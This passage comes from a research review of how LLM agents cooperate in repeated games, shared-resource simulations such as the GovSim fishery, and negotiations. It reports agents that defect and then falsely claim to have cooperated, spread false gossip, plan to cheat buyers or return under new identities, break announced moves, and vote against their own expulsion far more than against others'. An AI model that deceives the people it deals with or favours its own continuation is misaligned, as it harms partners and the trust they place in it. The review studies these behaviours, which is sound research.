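Reputation worked far better in the gossip experiments, where no two agents met twice and cooperation reached between 60% and 100%, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues prove that self-interested agents need two conditions to cooperate in this donation game. There must be no known last round, since backward induction otherwise rules out donating, even if everyone can see every move. Agents other than the recipient must also learn what the donor chose. Consistent with this proof, the reasoning models cooperated at high rates only when both conditions held.

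Several differences could explain why gossip succeeded where the records in *CoopEval* did not. Zhu and colleagues weighted the next round's payoff at 0.99, compared with 0.8 in *CoopEval*, and tested one model at a time. Their agents also received judgements along with facts, because each recipient's message took one of five tones, which could express praise or criticism. In *CoopEval*, agents saw only a list of moves and had to decide for themselves whether a past defection had been fair.

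Another test suggests that the judgements mattered. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply. Telling agents that 1 was good and 0 was bad helped, but several models still cooperated less than they had with full messages. A record of conduct can apparently replace a fixed partner if the game has no known end, but the next partner must receive the record and understand it as everyone else does.

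Agents can also lie about one another. In one test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped donating to agents that kept defecting. When Zhu and colleagues let donors report their own actions, weaker models sometimes defected and claimed to have cooperated, which eventually lowered their payoffs.

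### Reputation across generations

Successful strategies may also spread as people replace old agents with new ones. Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, simulated this with 12 agents that each began with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, donors chose how much to give to a recipient, who received twice that amount. A donor saw how much its recipient had last given, how much the agent who received that gift had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. The six richest agents then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The simulation repeated this for ten generations.

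Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents became more generous over the generations, GPT-4o's became less so, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's showed no clear trend. By the end, average holdings reached the thousands in some of Claude's runs but stayed in the tens for GPT-4o. Generosity declined in all five GPT-4o runs, while the results for the other two models varied widely from run to run.

Survival depended on wealth, and giving made an agent poorer unless others rewarded its generosity. Generous agents could therefore spread only if donors gave less to stingy recipients. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they replaced, compared with two generations of GPT-4o's best run. Vallinder and Hughes infer that Claude's agents had developed norms that rewarded giving and punished free-riding. In another version, agents could spend some of their wealth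 to punish others, and only Claude's agents used this to increase cooperation.

Zhu and colleagues object that the game had a fixed number of rounds, so cooperation was not an equilibrium for self-interested agents. If so, Claude's generosity must have another source, such as its training, and the records only helped protect it from free-riders. GPT-4o's agents had the same records and number of rounds, but their cooperation still declined.

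## Sharing a renewable resource

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting today affects later rounds only if the partner reacts. In a shared fishery, today's catch also affects later catches directly, because fish left in the water breed. Even someone fishing a lake alone would therefore hold back this month to catch more later.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of this problem, and several later studies reuse its fishery. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently.

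### The arithmetic of the lake

Five agents can take 50 tons from a full lake every month, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. That gives each agent 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over 12 months. If they empty the lake in the first month instead, each gets 20 tons and then nothing, which is 10 tons more in the first month but 110 tons less over the next 11.

Suppose the fishing continues after each month with probability δ. A sole owner who leaves one ton of fish in the lake has two tons next month, so waiting gives an expected catch at least as large as taking the ton now when 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.5.

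Five agents need a higher δ. If four of them take 10 tons each, the fifth can take the remaining 60 and leave nothing. Assuming that the others would respond to any smaller excess by emptying the lake themselves, holding back pays when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 60, which means δ ≥ 5/6, or about 0.83.

With N agents, the sustainable share is 50/N and a lone overfisher can take 50 + 50/N. The condition becomes

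(50/N)/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 50/N, which means δ ≥ N/(N + 1).

Setting N to 1 gives the sole owner's threshold of 0.5 again. For 100 agents, the threshold is 0.99.

If a group acting as one owner knows which month is last, its best plan is to empty the lake that month, because any fish left behind are worth nothing. An empty lake in the last month is therefore not a sign of failure. The group should take 50 tons a month for 11 months and all 100 tons in the twelfth, which gives each member 130 tons.

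Five self-interested agents would empty the lake before month 12. If one of them leaves a ton in month 11, it becomes two tons in month 12, but all five share those, so that agent gets back only 0.4 tons. Each would therefore rather empty the lake in month 11, and by backward induction, the same reasoning leads them to empty it in month one.

### Why a stock collapses

Agents can empty a shared lake in three ways. An agent may want to preserve the stock but miscalculate how much it can take. A group may know the right total but fail to agree on each member's share, or its members may each take more because they expect the others to. Or an agent may understand the consequences and overfish anyway because it gives little weight to later catches. Only this last case is a failure of the shadow of the future.

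Some experiments can help distinguish these causes. Telling agents the sustainable catch should correct arithmetic errors, and letting them talk should help them coordinate. Knowing the sustainable catch does not make agents value next year's fish more, so if that information alone prevents overfishing, impatience was probably not the cause.

### GovSim in 2024

Piatti and colleagues used the same arithmetic in three stories, about fish, grazing land and river pollution. Their prompt asked each agent to optimise its income "in the long run over many months" and gave no end date. After each month, the agents learned one another's catches and could discuss them. The experimenters stopped every run after 12 months and ran each model five times per story.

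| Model | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |

No run with the other eight models in the main results lasted 12 months, and most collapsed in the first month. All of these models are now old.

Without discussion, the four models with the best survival rates overused the resource by 22% more. The agents rarely used discussion to threaten one another. An automated classifier labeled 54% of their messages as negotiation, 45% as information, and 1% as excuses or punishment. Most conversations ended with an agreed limit at or below the sustainable catch. The agents seem to have used discussion more to solve a coordination problem than to deter selfish partners.

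In another test, Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. They meant it to prompt the moral question "What if everybody did that?" Average survival rose by four months. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable catch, already calculated, so the gain may have come from the number rather than from moral reasoning.

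There is other evidence that the models struggled with the sum. When Piatti and colleagues asked them to choose a catch on their own, with no group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. (A more capable model would probably do better on both, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that one caused the other.)

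The experimenters introduced deliberate overuse by adding a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to settle on a norm. They told the newcomer to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. The share of runs lasting 12 months fell from 53% to 33%. In one run, the newcomer took a large first catch and then cut back after the others objected.

### Telling agents the sustainable catch

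A year later, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with most of the original models and some newer ones. Each model ran three times with the original prompt and three times with the added sentence. The table gives the average number of months survived, out of 12.

| Model | Original prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
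| GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 |

The most telling case is GPT-4o mini, whose agents each took exactly 20 tons in the first month under the original prompt, an equal share of the whole lake. With the added sentence, each took 10 tons a month for a year, the best possible result unless they emptied the lake in the final month. If the agents had emptied the lake under the original prompt because they cared only about the current month, the added sentence should not have changed their behavior. They seem to have mistakenly divided the whole stock by five, rather than the amount the lake could replace.

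Curvo and colleagues also tested a mathematically equivalent story in which, instead of catching fish, housemates had to remove rubbish before it made their home unlivable. Eight of 11 models lasted the full 12 months in every run, compared with three of the same 11 in the fishery. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as people do with household chores, but never did so when fishing. Neither the incentives nor the horizon can explain the improvement, since the arithmetic and the number of months were unchanged.

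Mixed groups had trouble because the agents began discussion only after the first catch. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o mini agent lasted 12 months every time. Groups with two GPT-4o mini agents lasted 6.3 months on average, and in groups with three, the lake collapsed in the first month. In the groups that survived the first month, GPT-4o mini cut its catch after the other agents proposed a limit, though sometimes too late.

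Newer models still fail often in a fishery of this kind. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. To stay in the game, each of the five agents needed 7 tons a month or had to draw on its savings. The lake could supply 50 tons a month, more than the 35 they needed in total, and the agents could talk to each other. Even so, the lake lasted 12 months, with at least one agent still fishing, in only 73% of 40 runs.

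### 120 rounds and one mistake

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed GovSim's discussions because they make it hard to see what each agent would do alone. All five agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized open model, with its built-in thinking mode switched off, and differed only in their labels, A0 to A4. The researchers compared several ways of prompting the agents to reason before choosing. The table shows the percentage of a 12-round game that the resource survived.

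| Reasoning prompt | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then choose | 47 | 21 | 12 |
| Predict the others, then choose | 63 | 20 | 14 |
| Theory of Scene | 99 | 72 | 85 |

Under the Theory of Scene prompt, each agent first works out whether everyone draws on the same resource and whether the task calls for dividing it. It then takes the share that goes with its label. The prompt does not mention the value of future rounds.

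The other prompts led to two different mistakes in the first round. Some agents that only reasoned and chose asked for half the pasture each. A sole owner should take half, because the rest grows back to full capacity, but five such requests add up to two and a half times the pasture. Agents that predicted the others' choices often expected heavy use and tried to use the pasture before the others did. This second mistake was a coordination failure, because an agent that trusted the others to limit their use would have had no reason to rush.

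Yuan and colleagues then ran the game for 120 rounds, ten times the usual length. In the fishery, agents with the Theory of Scene prompt kept the fish stock at full capacity almost to the end, then emptied the lake in the final rounds. The researchers describe the length as fixed and known, so this was close to the best plan for the group. It is also the clearest sign in these experiments that agents adjusted their use of a resource to the number of rounds remaining. Under the two next-best prompts, the fish stock collapsed well before the end.

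The agents did worse in the other two stories. Half the runs had collapsed by round 12 in the pasture and by round 28 in the polluted river. The agents usually took almost exactly half the stock, which was the sustainable amount. Then, in a single round, they divided the whole stock by five instead of half of it. GPT-4o mini made the same error in the fishery.

A longer game gives such a slip more chances to happen. If half of all runs fail by round 28 and the risk is constant, each round carries a risk of about 2.5%, and only one run in 20 would reach round 120. The agents could therefore lose the resource even if they valued the future highly.

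### An energy reserve that empties

An experiment with stored electricity seems at first to give stronger evidence of impatience. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents shared an electricity reserve. Each had 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare by day and needed 10 at night, so together they were 11 short in every round. Each agent could draw on the reserve, add to it, or switch off up to 3 kilowatt-hours of its own demand. Whatever the reserve could not supply came from the grid at a high price. The agents could not communicate or see one another's past actions.

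The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and started at 30. With stock S and capacity K, it regrew each day by

rS(1 − S/K),

which is greatest when the reserve is half full and then equals rK/4. The researchers set r so that this peak was above, equal to or below the 11 kilowatt-hours that the agents lacked. They ran each condition ten times for 24 rounds and measured how far the reserve fell, on average, below the level where it regrows fastest.

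They also calculated what self-interested users would do if they valued service in the next round at 0.90 or 0.95 times service in the current round. The table gives the average shortfall in per cent.

| Peak regrowth (kWh) | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 | Calculated, 0.90 | Calculated, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
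| 10.00 | 13 | 24 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 9.17 | 39 | 46 | 58 | 58 | 0 |

At the lowest regrowth rate, the reserve essentially ran out in 29 of 30 runs. If we ignore wear on the reserve, each agent could have prevented this by using about half a kilowatt-hour less electricity a night. Almost all the expensive grid power was bought in the second half of the runs, so the agents that emptied the reserve also paid for the power that replaced it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like "impatient optimisers".

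The match with a weight of 0.90 is striking, especially for Grok. But the agents never saw a weight, which the researchers used only in their calculations, and they didn't know how long the run would last. A fully patient agent would use a weight of 0.90 if it expected ten rounds in all, and 0.95 if it expected twenty. Agents that guessed ten rounds would therefore have produced much the same result without undervaluing the future.

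The match also fails in another condition, where the researchers raised both regrowth and demand. A weight of 0.90 then implies a shortfall of 19%, but the models' shortfalls were between 63% and 72%. No single weight near 0.90 fits both sets of results.

At the lowest regrowth rate, more reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10%, but GPT-5.4 mini and Grok did not improve. Since the prompt and payoffs stayed the same, poor planning probably explains much of Gemini's overuse. The cause is still unclear for the other two models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, misunderstanding of regrowth and failed coordination could each explain their results.

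### Many rounds, but seldom a different horizon

An experiment with long games can look like a test of the shadow of the future even when nothing about the future differs between its conditions. The table lists what the experimenters changed, including in Willis, Du and colleagues' game with hundreds of agents.

| Study | Rounds | What differed between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | up to 12 | model, story, discussion, added sentence, newcomer |
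| Curvo and colleagues | up to 12 | model, story, added sentence, language, mix of models |
| Yuan and colleagues | up to 12 or 120 | reasoning prompt, group size, number of rounds |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | 24 | regrowth, demand, reasoning effort |
| Willis, Du and colleagues | 20 | model, attitude, group size |
| Rehm | up to 12 | scarcity, power to make laws, reasoning, savings |

Only Yuan and colleagues varied the length of the game, using 12 or 120 rounds. They used the longer game to test endurance, and reported when the resource ran out and how much the agents harvested. They did not report whether agents took less in the opening rounds of the longer game than in those of the shorter one.

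None of the six told agents a continuation probability and then varied it. In the original fishery, where the threshold is 5/6, agents that know the sustainable catch could play once with δ at 0.6 and once at 0.95. If they hold back in both cases, they are not responding to δ. Emptying the lake only at 0.6 couldn't be explained by a failure to calculate the sustainable catch. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' single-choice test, where a continuing game increased restraint, but payoffs depended only on the current round.

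### Hundreds of agents

A selfish agent has less reason to let a shared stock regrow as the group gets larger, because it bears a smaller part of the damage it does. This incentive weakens quickly with group size in the commons that Willis, Du and colleagues used. In each round, an agent takes either a modest share of the stock or twice that. If everyone always takes the modest share, the stock stays full and each agent earns 40 points over 20 rounds.

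Suppose one agent always takes double and the rest never react. In a group of four, the game's formula implies that the stock falls to 46% of capacity by the last round. The overuser earns about 46 points and the others 23 each. In a group of 256, the stock stays above 99%. The overuser then earns about 80 points, and the others lose little, still earning almost 40 each.

The other agents also cannot single out the one that did not hold back. Each agent sees only how many members held back in the previous round, so a punishment falls on everyone. This helps to explain why selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups.

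Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game under collective instructions and 512 under selfish ones. Claude's and Gemini's selfish strategies were less distinct from their collective ones in the commons than in two games without a stock. One would expect this if the models took into account that even a selfish player gains from regrowth. But the measure of distinctness also falls when strategies of the same kind vary more among themselves, so greater variation may explain the result instead.

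Large groups face a coordination problem even when every member is trying to cooperate. Yuan and colleagues put up to 100 agents on a resource with a capacity of 100 units. With 100 agents, the sustainable share is half a unit each, but agents can take only whole units. Half of them must therefore take one unit and the other half none, and they have to arrange this without talking. With the Theory of Scene prompt, survival in the fishery and pasture was as good with 20 agents as with five. Under every other prompt, the resource nearly collapsed once groups had 50 agents.

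### Agents that write their own laws

People who share a fishery often agree on rules, and Rehm let agents do the same. After each month's catch, the agents could talk and propose laws written as short computer programs. A law could cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. The software tested each proposal on a copy of the game and showed the agents a summary of its effects. They then voted, and any law with a majority stayed in force.

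Rehm ran this with a lake whose capacity stayed at 100 tons, and with lakes whose capacity shrank to 65 or 56. By the end, the sustainable catch was 50, 32.5 or 28 tons respectively. The five agents together needed 35 tons, so the smallest lake could feed only four of them. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted 12 months without any agent starving.

| Final capacity | Without laws | With laws |
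|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 52.5 | 75 |
| 65 tons | 5 | 5 |
| 56 tons | 0 | 2.5 |

Laws seem to have helped when there was enough for everyone, but they made no clear difference under scarcity. With 40 runs in each condition, the benefit when there was enough is significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21).

The agents identified that the harshest lake required expelling a member and often proposed it, but then voted the proposal down. Across all three lakes, 17% of proposed laws named someone to expel in their summary, and 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

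To find out why, Rehm took one expulsion law from an earlier run and put versions of it to a vote under controlled conditions. The law passed 8% of the time when the member would leave at once and the summary named them, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come only in a later crisis and the summary showed no victim.

Two changes helped on the harshest lake, each raising the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. One gave the agents a common fund of 100 tons, more than enough to cover a shortage of at most 7 tons a month for a year. Ten of the 11 groups that succeeded with the fund kept all five members. The other change let the agents reason at greater length before proposing and voting. Reasoning models had often been free-riders in public goods games, but here extra reasoning made agents more willing to pass expulsion laws. All 11 groups that succeeded with this change survived by losing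 members.

Expulsion also shows a limit of the shadow of the future. Making a sacrifice for a healthier lake next year benefits an agent only if it will still be fishing then. In seven of the eight models, agents were less willing to vote for their own proposal when the summary named them for expulsion than when it named another agent. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own proposals 85% of the time when another agent would be expelled, but 3% when it would be expelled itself. Yet changing one sentence of the prompt could raise agents' approval of their own expulsion from 2.5% to 91%, even though they would gain nothing from later rounds.

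## Negotiating repeatedly with the same parties

Time matters in a negotiation for two reasons. Two firms may lose money each day they haven't signed a contract, and after they sign, they may have to negotiate the next one with each other. The shadow of the future is the prospect of that next contract. It doesn't include the cost of delay, which would matter just as much to firms that will never meet again.

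Economists often call both of these patience, so it is easy to mistake an experiment on delay for one on future dealings. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of delay, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing how to split a gain of 1. Each refusal uses up a round, and each party values a share next round at a fraction d of the same share now. Let x be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes and y the seller's share when the seller proposes. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so

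x = 1 − d_S·y and y = 1 − d_B·x, which gives x = (1 − d_S)/(1 − d_B·d_S).

If d is 0.9 for both parties, a buyer who proposes first gets 53% of the gain. If only the buyer's d falls to 0.4, the buyer gets 16%. In both cases the parties settle at once, and neither expects to see the other again.

### The cost of delay within one deal

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how agents handle delay in a supply chain. A seller who could make an item for 30 and a buyer who could resell it for 60 had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be around 80 or 40 units. The prompt gave both agents both values of d, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Across all their tests, Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

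The table shows the main tests, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The last column reduces the gains according to how long the parties took.

| Agents | Agreement | Rounds | Share of possible gains | Share after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
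| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Rational benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The agents nearly always reached a deal, usually a good one, but took more than twice as long as rational bargainers would have. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the most capable models never did. Liang and Xu treat the last column as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses, since a round between two models takes seconds.

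The agents did respond to the stated cost of waiting. They took 3.39 rounds on average when d was 0.9 for both, and 2.63 when the buyer's d was 0.4, although the benchmark was 1.25 in both cases. The two values of d explained 90% of the variation in how the parties split the gains that the design could account for. The split also varied by the models' developer. Under the same prompts, buyers got 40% of the gains on average when both agents were OpenAI models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

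Models can therefore use a number that describes how much value is lost over time. But each negotiation was separate, so nobody could lose a future customer by bargaining too hard.

### What the next deal should change

Negotiators who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to be honest now. Much of what they tell each other is cheap talk, meaning messages that don't bind the sender or directly affect either side's payoff. A listener has good reason to ignore such messages when the speaker would gain by lying. Reputation and repeated interaction can make them credible, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its review of the theory.

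The threshold formula gives a rough idea of how much future this takes. In a simulated market built by Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, a seller earns $4 on an honest sale of a high-quality item and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. Suppose there is one sale per round and a cheated buyer never returns. Honesty then pays when

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 6, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

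The same calculation applies to a promise that a party could profitably break.

A longer future can also make parties tougher. Suppose a supplier can accept terms worth 10 today, or walk away with nothing and so convince the customer to offer 15 instead of 10 in every later deal. Walking away costs 10 now and gains 5 each time they meet again, so it pays when

5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, which means δ ≥ 2/3.

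Theory therefore predicts that parties who expect to meet again will lie less and break fewer promises. But they may also refuse acceptable deals early on to earn a reputation for toughness, so they won't necessarily agree more often. Both motives disappear in a deal that everyone knows is the last.

### Five parties, one of them an obstructor

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of repeated negotiation between language model agents. Five agents played a series of 20 games, each a negotiation over a project such as a permit scheme for small freight depots in Chicago. A deal had to settle five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Every agent had private scores for the options, adding up to at most 100, and a private minimum score below which it should refuse a deal.

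The agents took turns proposing a complete deal, and the first deal to win four of the five votes, including the proposer's, became final. If no deal passed within 15 rounds, each agent received only its minimum. One agent had the secret goal of ending without a deal and had instructions to hide this behind a plausible public role. The other four could pass a deal without its vote, and in every game at least seven of the possible deals gave each of them at least its minimum.

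After each game, agents in the trust conditions read the full public record and updated a private score between 0 and 1 for every other party, starting from 0.5. These scores were the only thing they carried into the next game. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of scoring:

- In the beta reputation system, the model counts good and bad acts by each party, such as a compromise that answers another party's objection or an unexplained reversal. Software then calculates the score as (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2), after scaling each game's counts and giving older games less weight.
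- With a rubric, the model calculates five measures of obstruction. They include how often a party's rejection was one of the two that sank a deal, how few votes its own proposals won, and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. The model chooses how to weight them.
- In free-form scoring, the model picks its own criteria. It mostly chose consistency and willingness to compromise.

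With the rubric and the free-form method, the new score is 0.7 times the old score plus 0.3 times the latest game's score, so one bad game can lower a score of 0.5 only to 0.35.

All three methods worked quickly. By the fifth game, in groups with two hard bargainers, between 82.5% and 100% of assessments ranked the obstructor below every honest party. Of the study's two main models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with free-form scoring and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did best with the rubric. The beta system came second for both.

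### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

Some agents with scores also received advice on using them, which was to accept a tolerable deal when trusted parties backed it, to doubt the motives of distrusted parties, and to stop trying to win votes that were already lost. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal. The columns for real scores average the three scoring methods. In two controls, agents received the advice with meaningless scores, which were random in one control and all 0.5 in the other.

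| Model and group | No scores | Real scores | Real scores, advice | Random scores, advice | Fixed scores, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 46.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 33.5 | 31.0 |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 44.3 | 52.0 | 46.5 | 36.5 |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 39.2 | 65.0 | 55.5 | 49.0 |

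Grok had the largest gain, from 45.5% to 68.5%, with one hard bargainer and either free-form or beta scores. Sarker and colleagues conclude that accurate scores don't help unless agents learn how to use them. This fits Grok's results well, but advice added almost nothing for Gemini. Scores alone may have helped Gemini a little in one group, although no single scoring method gave a statistically clear gain without advice.

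To test whether the advice had improved the agents' scores or only how they used them, the researchers gave advised Grok agents the scores that unadvised agents had formed. Agreement still rose by 25 points on average in the groups with one hard bargainer, nearly as much as when advised agents formed their own scores. So the unadvised agents' scores were already good enough to reach many more deals.

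In groups with two hard bargainers, the voting records show that about 90% of Gemini's failed games with scores included a proposal that every honest party could have accepted but that one hard bargainer and the obstructor rejected. The hard bargainer usually identified the obstructor but almost never recognized that its own vote was decisive because the obstructor was certain to vote no.

These results come from models that had room to improve. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, when reasoning, already reached deals in about 95% of games without any scores.

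### What the agents knew about later games

The trust study varied what agents knew about the past. No prompt told agents that another game would follow, and every series had 20 games, so the experiment was not designed to vary the shadow of the future.

The experiment may have slightly lengthened the shadow of the future by accident. Agents with scores read that these were "carried across episodes" and that the other parties were scoring them in the same way, so they could infer that more games would come and that their conduct would count. Agents without scores read neither statement. Comparing the two groups therefore can't separate the effect of a record of past conduct from the effect of a hint about future games. The measured effect of the advice doesn't have this problem, because advised and unadvised agents had the same hint.

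The study also cannot show whether agents bargain hard to build a reputation, because the hard bargainers were instructed to do so. It does contain one sign that toughness can earn respect. With free-form scores and advice, Grok's hard bargainers gave the obstructor an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from the more flexible agents. The researchers suggest that hard bargainers often took steady rejection as a sign of reliability. However, the same parties always played the same roles, so the difference may have another cause.

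### Telling sellers that customers will return

One experiment did tell agents whether they would meet again. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play four experts and four customers in a market similar to car repair. Each customer has a big or a small problem, and only the experts can tell which. A big treatment costs an expert 6 and solves either problem, while a small one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. An expert can therefore profit by giving the small treatment and charging for the big one. The prompt stated either that there would be "no future interactions" or that the game had 16 rounds with the same players.

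When the game lasted only one round, experts who weren't told to consider others always intended to cheat, and customers stayed away. With 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all customers were buying by the fourth round, but almost all of these experts still intended to cheat. Telling experts in one sentence to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer nearly eliminated undertreatment, and it improved honesty far more than adding 15 rounds did.

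Erlei and Meub also varied whether customers could recognise an expert from earlier rounds. Being recognisable made experts with no stated goal about six percentage points less likely to plan to undertreat a customer, but hardly changed the plans of experts told to maximise their own payoff. In markets with these payoff-maximising experts, customers earned less when they could recognise experts, making $55 in total over the 16 rounds compared with $160 when experts were anonymous. They would have earned $102 by never buying.

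The customers' willingness to return helps to explain the cheating. Undertreated customers could tell, because their problem remained, but they kept returning as long as prices were low. An expert who expects no punishment has no reason to be honest, however many rounds remain. The cheating also fits backward induction, since everyone knew the game would end after round 16. An indefinite horizon could have made honesty an equilibrium, but Erlei and Meub did not test one.

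Customers appeared to respond to the future in one way. When experts were instructed to be fair, customers stayed out of the single-round market but entered the 16-round market from the first round, although the price of the big treatment was still about 8. Trying an expert is worth more to customers who can use what they learn in later rounds. Erlei and Meub also interpret the early entry as a tendency to explore.

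### Ratings, deposits and the last sale

Real sellers often behave worse before they leave a market. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. In their own market, GPT-4o played buyers and sellers who dealt with one another over many rounds, with public ratings from buyers. When the researchers asked the GPT-4o sellers about their plans, all of them described plans to cheat near the end, and 63% described plans to return under a new identity.

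The sellers' behavior is less clear-cut. The number of low-quality items was highest in the first round, at 48, and then settled between 10 and 13, with no obvious increase at the end. Questions about cheating may also have suggested it to the sellers.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which a buyer could win by paying $1 to challenge a false claim. Cheating still earns $6, but a successful challenge turns that into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share q of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8q on average, so honesty, which earns $4, is more profitable once q exceeds a quarter. Fraudulent sales fell from 46 to 14 per run, while sellers' profits rose by about a third and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Like the contracts in *CoopEval*, deposits work as well in the last round as in the first.

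### Promises and trust over several rounds

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds of six different games. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its move. In a public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least 97% of their announcements in the first round and at most 10% by the end. If an expected future makes agents keep their word, they should do so from the start, when the most rounds lie ahead. The pattern here was closer to the reverse, and the two models seem to have become honest by seeing the results of dishonesty rather than by anticipating them.

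Results differed for other combinations of model and game. GPT-5.2 broke over 90% of its announcements throughout a game about splitting a restaurant bill. In a game where one player must volunteer to accept a lower payoff, the share it broke rose from 10% to over 33%. Llama 4 Maverick also broke announcements in the restaurant game, but it did so by announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones, which left everyone better off.

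These results have no good one-shot comparison. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same six games for a single round and found that agents broke 57% of promises. But the researchers had assigned those promises, and the two studies had no models in common.

Trust games allow a more direct comparison. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had chatbots play a version in which the sender chooses how much to hand over, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver chooses how much to return. The chatbots played it once, for six rounds, and for up to six rounds with a 5/6 chance (δ) of continuing after each round, decided by a die roll. People sent and returned considerably more in the six-round game than in the single-round game.

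Among the chatbots, only Claude sent more in the first of six rounds than in a single game, and it did not do so when a die roll could end the game. ChatGPT-4 sent about the same amount in both cases but returned 51% of its points instead of about 32%, as a receiver might to win the sender's trust for the next round. These were the public chatbots of late 2023. Each played both sides of several games within one conversation, so none of them faced a separate partner.

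*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) includes early tests that varied only what GPT models, playing the sender in a trust game, were told about its length. They were told how many rounds remained, nothing about the length, or that the game might stop at any point with some probability. Their behaviour did not differ significantly across the three conditions. In the main experiment, senders knew how many of the ten rounds remained, yet o1-mini, told to maximise profit, reasoned about "this one-shot game" and sent nothing. Against a receiver that returned everything, o1-mini earned a third of what it could have, while DeepSeek-R1, which tried small amounts first and raised them when the money came back, earned three quarters.

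### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave negotiating agents a continuation probability and varied it while holding everything else fixed. Erlei and Meub came closest, but they compared a single round with a known total of 16 rounds. The trust-game tests that mentioned a chance of the game stopping used models that are now old.

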